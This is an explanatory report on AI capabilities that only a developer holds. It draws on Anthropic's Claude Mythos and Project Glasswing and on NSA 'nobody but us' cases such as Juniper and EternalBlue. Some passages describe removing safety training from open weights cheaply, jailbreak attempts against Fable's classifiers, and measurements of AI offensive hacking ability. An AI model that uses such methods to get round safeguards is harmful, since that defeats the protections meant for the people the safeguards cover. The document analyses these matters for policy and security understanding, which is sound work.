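# AI capabilities that only the developer has: why they arise, how long they last and who should be given access

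## How frontier models are built, restricted and released

An exclusive AI capability is something that one actor can do with an AI model at a given date and that no other actor can do at comparable cost. A small number of companies build the most capable models, called frontier models, and each company decides who may use them. It can keep a new model for its own staff, give access to selected customers, or sell the public a version that refuses some kinds of work. As long as nobody else has a model as good, the company and perhaps a few partners can do things that everyone else cannot. This became a practical issue in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not release it.

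### Training and weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by a great many connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fitted to any use. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars,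 which is a large part of the reason so few organisations do it.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples, or they reward the outputs they want and penalise the rest. The reward may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Bengio and colleagues found that, by early 2026, a growing share of improvement came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities.

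A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Whoever has the file can run the model, copy it and train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call these models open source, although most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code.

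### Running a model and limiting what it does

Running a trained model takes hardware. The provider of a closed model supplies it, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (an API). Users of an open-weight model have to own the hardware or rent it from a cloud company, which is an obstacle for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining such models takes so much computing power and expertise. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes a model that is available from one that is accessible. Weights that are free to download may be useless to a person without hardware, a usable interface or the right skills, while a closed model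 with a simple chat window can reach a mass audience.

A model's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. Two groups with the same weights can therefore get quite different results. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, using methods such as prompts, scaffolds, extra computing and further training.

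Developers also use safeguards to restrict what people can do with a model. In post-training, they teach the model to refuse certain requests. They also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor usage for signs of abuse, and ban accounts. Only the trained refusals are in the weights, so a copy run elsewhere comes without the other safeguards. The refusals do not hold up well either once someone has the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. When Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence, attackers still got past them at a high rate, though developers had made progress.

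A developer can use its own model without the restrictions it places on customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards and which the company used in some of its tests. Even after a model is released publicly, its developer may therefore still be able to do things with it that customers can't.

### What the developer can take back

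*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release instead of just "open" and "closed": fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable and fully open. Later frameworks use different levels. The table sorts the main options by what the developer can still do once other people are using the model.

| Release option | Monitor use? | Withdraw access? | Change the model afterwards? |
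|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use: only the developer's staff run the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted access: vetted users get a more capable or less restricted model through the developer's service | Yes, with known users | Yes, user by user | Yes |
| Outputs only: the model runs inside a product, and users receive a finished result | Yes, together with the company that sells the product | Yes | Yes |
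| Public service: anyone can use the model through an app or API, with safeguards | Yes, but across a far larger and less familiar set of users | Yes | Yes |
| Gated download: approved researchers receive the weights | Only through what recipients agree to report | Only if recipients delete their copies | Only if recipients install the new version |
| Open weights: anyone can download | No | No | The developer can publish a new version, which nobody has to adopt |

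A developer may make heavy use of a model that no customer has heard of. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts a company's internal use at the most closed end of its spectrum of options.

A developer can release the same weights under two of these options at once. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the publicly sold Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas, and Mythos goes only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. In August 2026 it added a route that gives users only the model's outputs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this by arguing that direct access carries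 the most risk, while a user who receives only a suggested repair cannot steer the model towards an attack.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, and this has happened. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 became unavailable to its users, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A similar order could not have removed an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

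*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends gated downloads for frontier models that pass a danger threshold but have clear scientific value. The approach follows biomedical repositories such as the UK Biobank, which admit only credentialed researchers and hold them to security standards. Gating lets the developer choose who receives the model, but for each copy it releases, the developer still loses all the controls that Toh and Jain list: monitoring, rate limits, detecting odd activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down.

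Publishing a model's weights permanently gives everyone access to its capabilities. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse the release. Their framework is somewhat more credible on this point because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, co-wrote it. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which puts off casual users, but determined people will find another copy. Open models also have considerable benefits. Outside researchers can study their internals, small language communities can adapt them, and hospitals or firms can run them without sending their data to anyone. A developer that is unsure can hold the weights now and publish them later, though this delays any benefits.

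### Flaws, exploits and patches

Most of the evidence on exclusive capabilities comes from computer security, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want, such as crash or leak data. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only machines that have it installed.

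The research organisation Epoch AI points out that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. A defender doesn't need an exploit but has to get the patch written and installed. The search for flaws is the same for both sides, so a model that is good at it can help either.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic said it had never before held such a review ahead of internal use. The public learned of the model in March, when the magazine Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had inadvertently made public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The draft described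 the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11%.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and set out the terms of access in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic committed up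 to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

No rule required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, and the company said explicitly that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to precautions against catastrophic risks, did not. Its stated reason was the model's skill at cyberattacks. By the company's account, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, who tested the model at Anthropic,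 wrote in May in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they had been most concerned by its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete one.

Anthropic did not set out to train this skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, other developers should reach the same capability by improving their models at programming, without needing any secret about hacking. Anthropic drew the same conclusion in its April announcement, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely. It therefore planned to keep the capability exclusive only temporarily, to create a defender-first window, a period in which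 selected defenders have a model before it, or a substitute good enough for the same task, becomes widely available.

A company that sells AI models gains from a reputation for having the most powerful one, and outsiders could not try Claude Mythos. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in his same-day reaction, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He nonetheless thought the caution was warranted, partly because maintainers of widely used software such as Linux and curl were already reporting a surge of good AI-generated bug reports. Those reports are evidence of a real trend, but they also suggest that people outside Glasswing were finding plenty of flaws with models they already had.

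On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the programme, improving its coverage of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access. Anthropic also added a timeframe to its earlier forecast, saying it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

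In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. About a week later, it opened Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. The release is easier to reconcile with the earlier statement because Fable 5 blocked cybersecurity work that could help either attackers or defenders. The public got the model's general abilities, while only vetted users had access to the contested ones. In October, the company moved Glasswing's members into a broader verification programme with three tiers of access.

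The case for Glasswing thus rested on a claim that outsiders could not match the capability in April 2026 with the models and tools they had, and on a forecast that this lead would last long enough for defenders to repair anything that mattered. The length of the lead also affects who should have the model while it lasts, who should decide that, and what the developer may do with the model in the meantime.

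## The "nobody but us" test in signals intelligence

Intelligence agencies have long had to decide what to do with methods they think nobody else can use. The question comes up most in signals intelligence, which means intercepting and reading other people's communications. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does this work for the United States, calls a method NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", if it judges that the method is safe to keep because no adversary can match it. Public records show how some advantages that seemed to meet this standard later ended.

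### Friend and adversary on the same software

*Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017), an essay on the NSA's methods, starts with two cipher machines from the Second World War, Germany's Enigma and the United States' SIGABA. The Allies could attack Enigma and guard SIGABA without conflict, since neither side depended on the other's machine. That separation has largely gone. Governments all over the world run the same operating systems, and terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else. If the NSA leaves a flaw in Windows so that it can spy on a foreign army, the flaw also remains in the US government's own computers.

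NOBUS was an attempt to get around this. The United States would try to block every form of interception except those so difficult or inaccessible that only it could use them. Adversaries could know that such a method existed, as long as they couldn't replicate it.

Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, described the test publicly in 2013. As Benton's *Why everyone is left less secure when the NSA doesn’t help* summarises the position, the agency is not always "ethically or legally compelled" to help fix a flaw it knows about. Hayden's example was a weakness in encryption that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. In such a case, he said, "you have to make the judgment who else can do this?" If the answer is nobody, the agency may leave the weakness unfixed and use it.

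The security technologist Bruce Schneier rejects the premise in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016). Because everyone uses the same products, he writes, "Either everyone is more secure, or everyone is more vulnerable." Hayden's example is a possible exception, since a flaw that only one party can exploit exposes people to that party alone. The disagreement is about how many flaws only one party can exploit, and how long they stay that way. An agency also has to answer Hayden's question without seeing what its rivals have, because they too hide their supercomputers and discoveries.

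### Where the American advantage came from

Buchanan traces the NSA's lead to several sources. One was geography, since many of the world's main cables run through the United States or its close allies, and most traffic between South American countries passed through Miami. According to a leaked NSA estimate, about 90% of the world's internet traffic crossed the United States at one point. Another was legal reach, since American companies store data for much of the world and have to obey American legal demands. The NSA's PRISM programme, which used such demands, contributed to one in seven of the agency's reports, and the president's daily intelligence briefing reportedly cited its material 1,477 times in 2012. The agency also had mathematicians and computing power that few could afford, and secret knowledge, such as a software flaw that nobody else had found.

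A rival can't move the cables or compel American companies to hand over data, but it can buy computers, hire mathematicians and learn secrets. Even advantages that are hard to copy can lose value. As messaging services adopted encryption they could not undo themselves, the NSA's access to cables and companies produced less readable material, although no other country had gained the same access.

### Shared primes: a barrier of cost

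Two years after Hayden's remarks, academics described a weakness in Diffie-Hellman key exchange that closely fits the supercomputer example. Diffie-Hellman lets two computers agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Both use the same large prime number *p* and a base *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each can then calculate *g*^(*ab*) mod *p* and make the key from it. The eavesdropper has to work back to *a* or *b*, which takes an enormous amount of computing if *p* is large.

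However, most of this computing depends only on *p*. The computer scientists Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger explained in Princeton CITP's *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015) that an attacker can do most of the computing once for a given prime and then quickly break any connection that uses it. If the preparation takes an amount of computing *C* and each connection takes a further *d*, the average per connection is *C*/*n* + *d*, where *n* is the number of connections. Software makers had built the same few primes into millions of machines, so *n* was very large. Halderman and Heninger estimated that a machine able to crack one 1,024-bit prime, the most common size, each year would cost a few hundred million dollars. Cracking one such prime would give an attacker access to two-thirds of virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that organisations use to connect offices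 and staff.

The NSA could afford to build the machine on its budget of roughly $10 billion a year. Halderman and Heninger could not prove that it had done so, but thought this was the best explanation for the leaked accounts of its VPN decryption. They also warned that other large governments could build one too.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), an updated version of the research behind the 2015 article, cut the estimated cost to about $13 million. Chips for the first main stage of the work would cost $8 million, and chips for the second would cost $5 million. The second figure rests on an optimistic assumption that custom chips would reduce costs by a factor of 80, and the underlying estimate of the computing needed could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if the total were ten times higher, at $130 million, quite a few governments and large companies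 could afford it.

Adrian and colleagues also describe a similar advantage that has definitely ended. In the 1990s, US export rules limited some encryption to 512-bit primes, which only the NSA was supposed to be able to break. In 2015, the researchers did the preparation for one such prime in a week, using idle time on a few thousand processor cores for the early stages and a cluster of 36 machines for the rest. They could then break individual connections that used that prime in about 70 seconds. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the preparation time to about two days. The NSA's advantage ended because computing got cheaper and algorithms improved, without anyone having to steal a secret from the agency. Even so, in 2015, 8.4% of the sites that offered encrypted connections among the million most popular domains still accepted the weak keys.

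### Juniper: a back door with a new key

A back door is a deliberate weakness that lets someone who knows about it get past a system's protection. The NSA put one in Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that generates the random numbers encryption software uses to make its keys. By Buchanan's account, the agency had become the "sole editor" of the algorithm's official specification, and it reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the algorithm in some products.

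Dual_EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Someone who knows the number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can take a single output of the generator, work out its internal state and predict all its later output. Anyone else would have to calculate *d* from the two points, which would mean breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. The back door's exclusivity therefore depended on keeping *d* secret.

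In 2008, the American company Juniper Networks added Dual_EC, with its own *Q*, to the software of its NetScreen VPN devices. For *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of versions of that software. They found that other changes in the same release exposed the generator's raw output, so anyone who knew the right *d* could decrypt traffic. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably responsible, though Juniper denied acting at its direction. Checkoway and colleagues are more cautious. They found no way to know whether anyone ever held the matching *d*, and as far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes.

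In 2012, an unknown party got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who worked on the reconstruction, stressed in *On the Juniper Backdoor* (2015) that the intruder made no major changes to the encryption code, altering only its parameters. *Juniper* (2015), a blog post written within days of the disclosure, compares this to breaking in and changing the locks. The change let whoever had chosen the new *Q* read the traffic and shut out anyone who had been relying on the old one.

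Juniper, whose customers included the US government and NATO, distributed the altered software until December 2015. Testing the generator would not have revealed the change, because its output still looked random to anyone without the new key. Juniper's first repair only restored the old *Q*. The company agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

If the NSA did hold the original key, it judged the mathematics correctly. As far as anyone knows, nobody calculated or stole *d*. The capability may even have remained exclusive to one party at a time, but from 2012 that party was no longer the NSA.

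### EternalBlue: a secret that leaked

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that handles file sharing. A hacker who had a foothold in a network could use it to take over other machines quickly. One NSA employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite". The agency reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft, though its staff knew the risk. Another employee said that if the exploit got out, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable."

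Unlike the attack in Hayden's example, which required four acres of supercomputers, EternalBlue needed no special hardware, so anyone who obtained it could use it. The agency's advantage could therefore last only until the exploit leaked or someone else discovered the flaw.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools. The Washington Post's *NSA exploitation of software flaws poses risk* (2016) reported that the first batch included exploits for flaws in commercial firewalls that the makers had not yet patched, which put companies and government agencies at immediate risk. Defenders had some warning about EternalBlue, another of the tools, because someone, probably the NSA, told Microsoft about the flaw it exploited, and Microsoft issued a patch. Many organisations had not installed the patch when attackers built EternalBlue into the WannaCry malware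 in May 2017. The attack infected hundreds of thousands of computers and forced shutdowns throughout Britain's National Health Service.

Buchanan calls the decision to keep EternalBlue secret a judgement call that is hard to assess without knowing how valuable the intelligence was. That is fair, but the British hospitals later disrupted by WannaCry, which used the exploit, had no say in the decision.

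### Three ways to lose exclusivity

An actor can lose an exclusive capability when others match it, steal it or take it over. Secrecy does little to prevent matching when the barrier is cost, but the holder can follow prices and estimate when a rival will be able to pay. If the advantage is knowledge of a flaw, it is much harder to foresee when someone else will find the same flaw. Theft can end a lead overnight, however far behind the thief was, because the thief doesn't have to repeat the work. Others can take over a capability if it is inside a system they can alter, and the Juniper case suggests that a takeover can go unnoticed for years.

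Using a capability makes an agency more likely to lose it. Security companies find and publish the tools that agencies use against their targets, and the more people work with a tool, the more people could leak it. Buchanan therefore advises the United States to save its NOBUS methods for when it needs them most. The NSA has also warned in internal documents that an adversary who learns which encryption the agency can break will be able to avoid it, even without knowing the technical details.

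### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government has a formal procedure, called the vulnerabilities equities process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known or keep the flaw secret. "Equities" are the competing interests of different parts of government. Agencies that want to use a flaw have to weigh this against the interest in getting it fixed. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

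Michael Daniel, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, had earlier published some of the questions that officials consider, and *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* (Schneier, 2017) quotes several. Officials ask how widely critical infrastructure uses the vulnerable system, whether the flaw poses a significant risk if nobody patches it, and how badly the government needs the intelligence. Hayden's question is relevant to the second, because the risk depends on who else could exploit the flaw.

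According to Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, the government discloses 91% of the flaws it finds. Schneier doesn't find the number reassuring. Some flaws are useless for attack, so the NSA can raise its percentage by disclosing them and lose nothing. A single flaw among the remaining 9% could matter more than all the others, and EternalBlue was one that the government kept secret.

Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, has called the case for making the government disclose every vulnerability it finds a gross oversimplification. Schneier, in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, replies that Ledgett shows only that security takes more than finding and disclosing flaws, and that nobody disputes this. WannaCry gives both of them some support. Disclosure alone did not protect the many victims who had not installed the available patch. But if the NSA had told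 Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it, those victims would have had years to install the patch.

### A definition of exclusive capability

Hayden's test concerns what an adversary can do. To apply the idea to an AI model, it helps to spell out the comparison. Let *c*(*X*, *T*, *t*) be the lowest cost at which actor *X* can do task *T* to a stated standard at date *t*, counting money, time and skilled labour. Actor *A* has an exclusive capability if it can do *T* with its model and, for every other actor *X*,

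*c*(*X*, *T*, *t*) > *k* × *c*(*A*, *T*, *t*)

where *k* is a number, fixed in advance, that says how large a difference still counts as comparable. If an actor can't do the task at any price, its cost is infinite. The other actors may use any means they have, including other models, conventional software and human experts. If *A* shares its model with partners, they count as part of *A*.

No value of *k* is right for every purpose. If a task costs the holder $1,000 and everyone else at least $20,000, the capability is exclusive for *k* = 10 but not for *k* = 50. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of small firms might give up at $20,000 each, while a foreign intelligence service would pay that for one important target. A capability can therefore be exclusive by this definition and still fail Hayden's test, because an adversary may be willing to pay much more than the holder does.

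Secrecy is different from exclusivity. Cryptographers knew that an attacker could do the preparatory computation for a Diffie-Hellman prime once and reuse it, but few organisations could pay for that computation at 1,024 bits. Conversely, two agencies may both know about a flaw while each believes that only it knows. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview secret until March 2026, but public knowledge of the model did not end whatever exclusivity it had.

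A higher test score also does not show that a capability is exclusive. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in Mythos Preview's scores on many benchmarks, but it was comparing the model with its own previous one, Claude Opus 4.6. A model can lead a benchmark by a wide margin even if a rival would complete the same tasks with more attempts or better tools. It can also have an exclusive capability that no benchmark covers.

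If a model does a job somewhat more cheaply than the alternatives, outsiders can still do the job. But a very large saving can change how much of the work anyone does. Suppose a skilled researcher can find one serious flaw in a month and a model can find a thousand. Outsiders can still find a flaw, but the developer may be the only one able to find a thousand in a month, if nobody else can hire a thousand such researchers. A claim of exclusivity therefore has to specify the scale of the task.

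### How far the comparison with AI goes

NOBUS is not an established term for AI models, and no author seems to have applied it to one in print. But people have asked Hayden's question about Claude Mythos, and they disagree on the answer. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, concludes that firms without access to Mythos Preview had to use considerably less powerful AI tools. It cites independent evaluations in which the model beat the best publicly available American and Chinese models by a wide margin at finding and exploiting flaws. However, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that more than 100 security experts and executives told the US government in June 2026 that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work and "not uniquely good".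 Many of them had relevant experience because they regularly used other models for security audits. They were also asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, and their case was stronger if the models were not unique.

The problem of shared software also applies to AI models. A model that can find flaws in an adversary's systems can also find them in one's own. A US official confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

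When the NSA reports a flaw to the software's maker, it can no longer use that flaw against anyone who installs the patch. An AI developer can report every flaw its model finds and still use the model to look for more. Anthropic's difficult decision is therefore who may use the model, rather than whether to disclose each flaw.

The NSA can also decide about each flaw separately, while a model comes with many capabilities at once. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, so it could not simply leave that skill out. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public version, Claude Fable 5, came with safeguards against both hacking and questions about sensitive biological capabilities. The developer might be alone in one of these fields and have several equals in the other, so it has to answer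 Hayden's question for each capability separately. A rival may also catch up in one field long before another. EternalBlue was a single exploit that a patch could stop, but a stolen copy of a model's weights would include all its capabilities, even any that the developer had not discovered.

Unlike an intelligence agency, which preserves an advantage by using it sparingly, a company makes money by selling it. About two months after giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, Anthropic began selling a restricted model of the same class. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the public release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The timing doesn't prove that money drove the decision, but the NSA never had investors or paying customers to consider when it decided whether to keep an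 exploit.

It is also less clear who "us" is. The NSA, which coined "nobody but us", meant the US government, sometimes together with close allies. The group with access to Mythos consisted of Anthropic and the organisations it chose, some of them foreign. The export control directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would have defined the group by nationality, by barring foreign nationals from both models. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that the NSA was using the model for attacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. If so, part of the NSA's advantage now depends on a model that a private company built and also provides to others.

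## Why a developer can do what outsiders cannot

A developer can be ahead of everyone else for six reasons. It may have unreleased weights, safeguards that apply only to other people, more computing power to use on each task, better software around the model, the ability to inspect the model and train it further, or assets outside the model, such as private data and a laboratory. Usually a lead has several of these causes. Which ones are present matters because an outsider can overcome some of them by applying for access or spending money, and others only by training a frontier model.

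### Unreleased weights

The simplest case is a developer that has trained a better model and not let anyone else use it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, and that OpenAI did not expect to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, was a different model, so customers still could not use the one that had done the olympiad problems.

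The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months being tested and refined inside the company before release (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025). Companies may also have reasons to wait longer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether AI companies would release a model that could speed up AI research. The most common argument for keeping it internal was competitive advantage (12 interviews), ahead of scarce computing power (10) and fear that the capability would spread (6). One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell only cheaper models distilled from it, in which case the best model would never be released.

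To match a model whose weights are unreleased, an outsider has to train an equally good model, steal the weights, or get the same results from a weaker model. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result within days of OpenAI's. Other researchers matched the result with a scaffold, which is software that has a model check and improve its own proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics with off-the-shelf models, cites a 2025 paper whose title reports winning gold at the same olympiad with a "model-agnostic verification-and-refinement pipeline", meaning a scaffold that is not tied to one model. OpenAI was the only one with the capability for days at most, even though it kept its weights private for months.

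### Safeguards

Safeguards can let one group of people do more than another with the same model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, have the same weights, as do their later versions. In Fable, when separate AI systems called classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. In the company's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress.

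Fable's users therefore lack permission, which Anthropic can grant one field at a time. Its planned programme for biologists was to offer Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Fable and Mythos looked much alike in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists nearly equal scores for them on a benchmark of scientific research (74.6% and 75.3%, respectively), but gives cybersecurity scores only for Mythos.

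These permissions have also limited outside researchers. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model tried every exercise three times. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before running any commands, so it scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's user verification, the same model scored 87.2%.

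Kassianik and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled experiment, since the test date and OpenAI's service had also changed. Their caution is justified, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a separate test of defensive work fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period, and verification does not obviously explain that drop. But all of the model's failures in the first Cybench run were refusals, so permission is very likely the main reason for the jump.

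Although Fable scored 0%, the public could still solve these exercises with other models. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them, and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4%, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. A safeguard on one model makes a capability exclusive only if no substitute is good enough. Several substitutes were good enough on Cybench, though its exercises are much simpler than the complete attacks that worried Anthropic.

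Someone with neither permission nor a substitute would have to get around the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on request after request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief initial trial. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough for it to notice the attempt.

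### Computing budget

An AI agent uses tokens at every step of a hard task, as it reads, reasons, runs commands and tries again. If it exhausts its token budget before it finishes, the attempt fails. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured how much the budget matters using 291 hacking tasks and the help of ten security professionals. It calculated each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

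Some of that gain may come from a second try rather than from longer attempts. According to the summary page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to tasks that the model had failed, so those tasks were also attempted twice. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)², so a 50% chance becomes 75% even if the second attempt is no longer than the first. An attacker who needs to succeed only once benefits from either kind of gain, so the 10.5-hour figure still indicates what a richer user can achieve.

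AISI found a more regular pattern when it tested seven models on two simulated attacks, one on a company network and one on an industrial control system. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rises with the logarithm of the token budget:

performance ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same amount, *b*. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. If a developer uses *r* times as many tokens as an outsider on the same model, the formula predicts a lead of *b* × log₁₀(*r*), which the outsider can close just by using *r* times as many tokens.

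Whether an outsider can afford the tokens depends on the scale of the task. At Mythos 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens would cost between $1,000 and $5,000 before any discount. A mid-sized company could pay that to check one important system, but checking 10,000 systems, at one attempt each, would cost between $10 million and $50 million.

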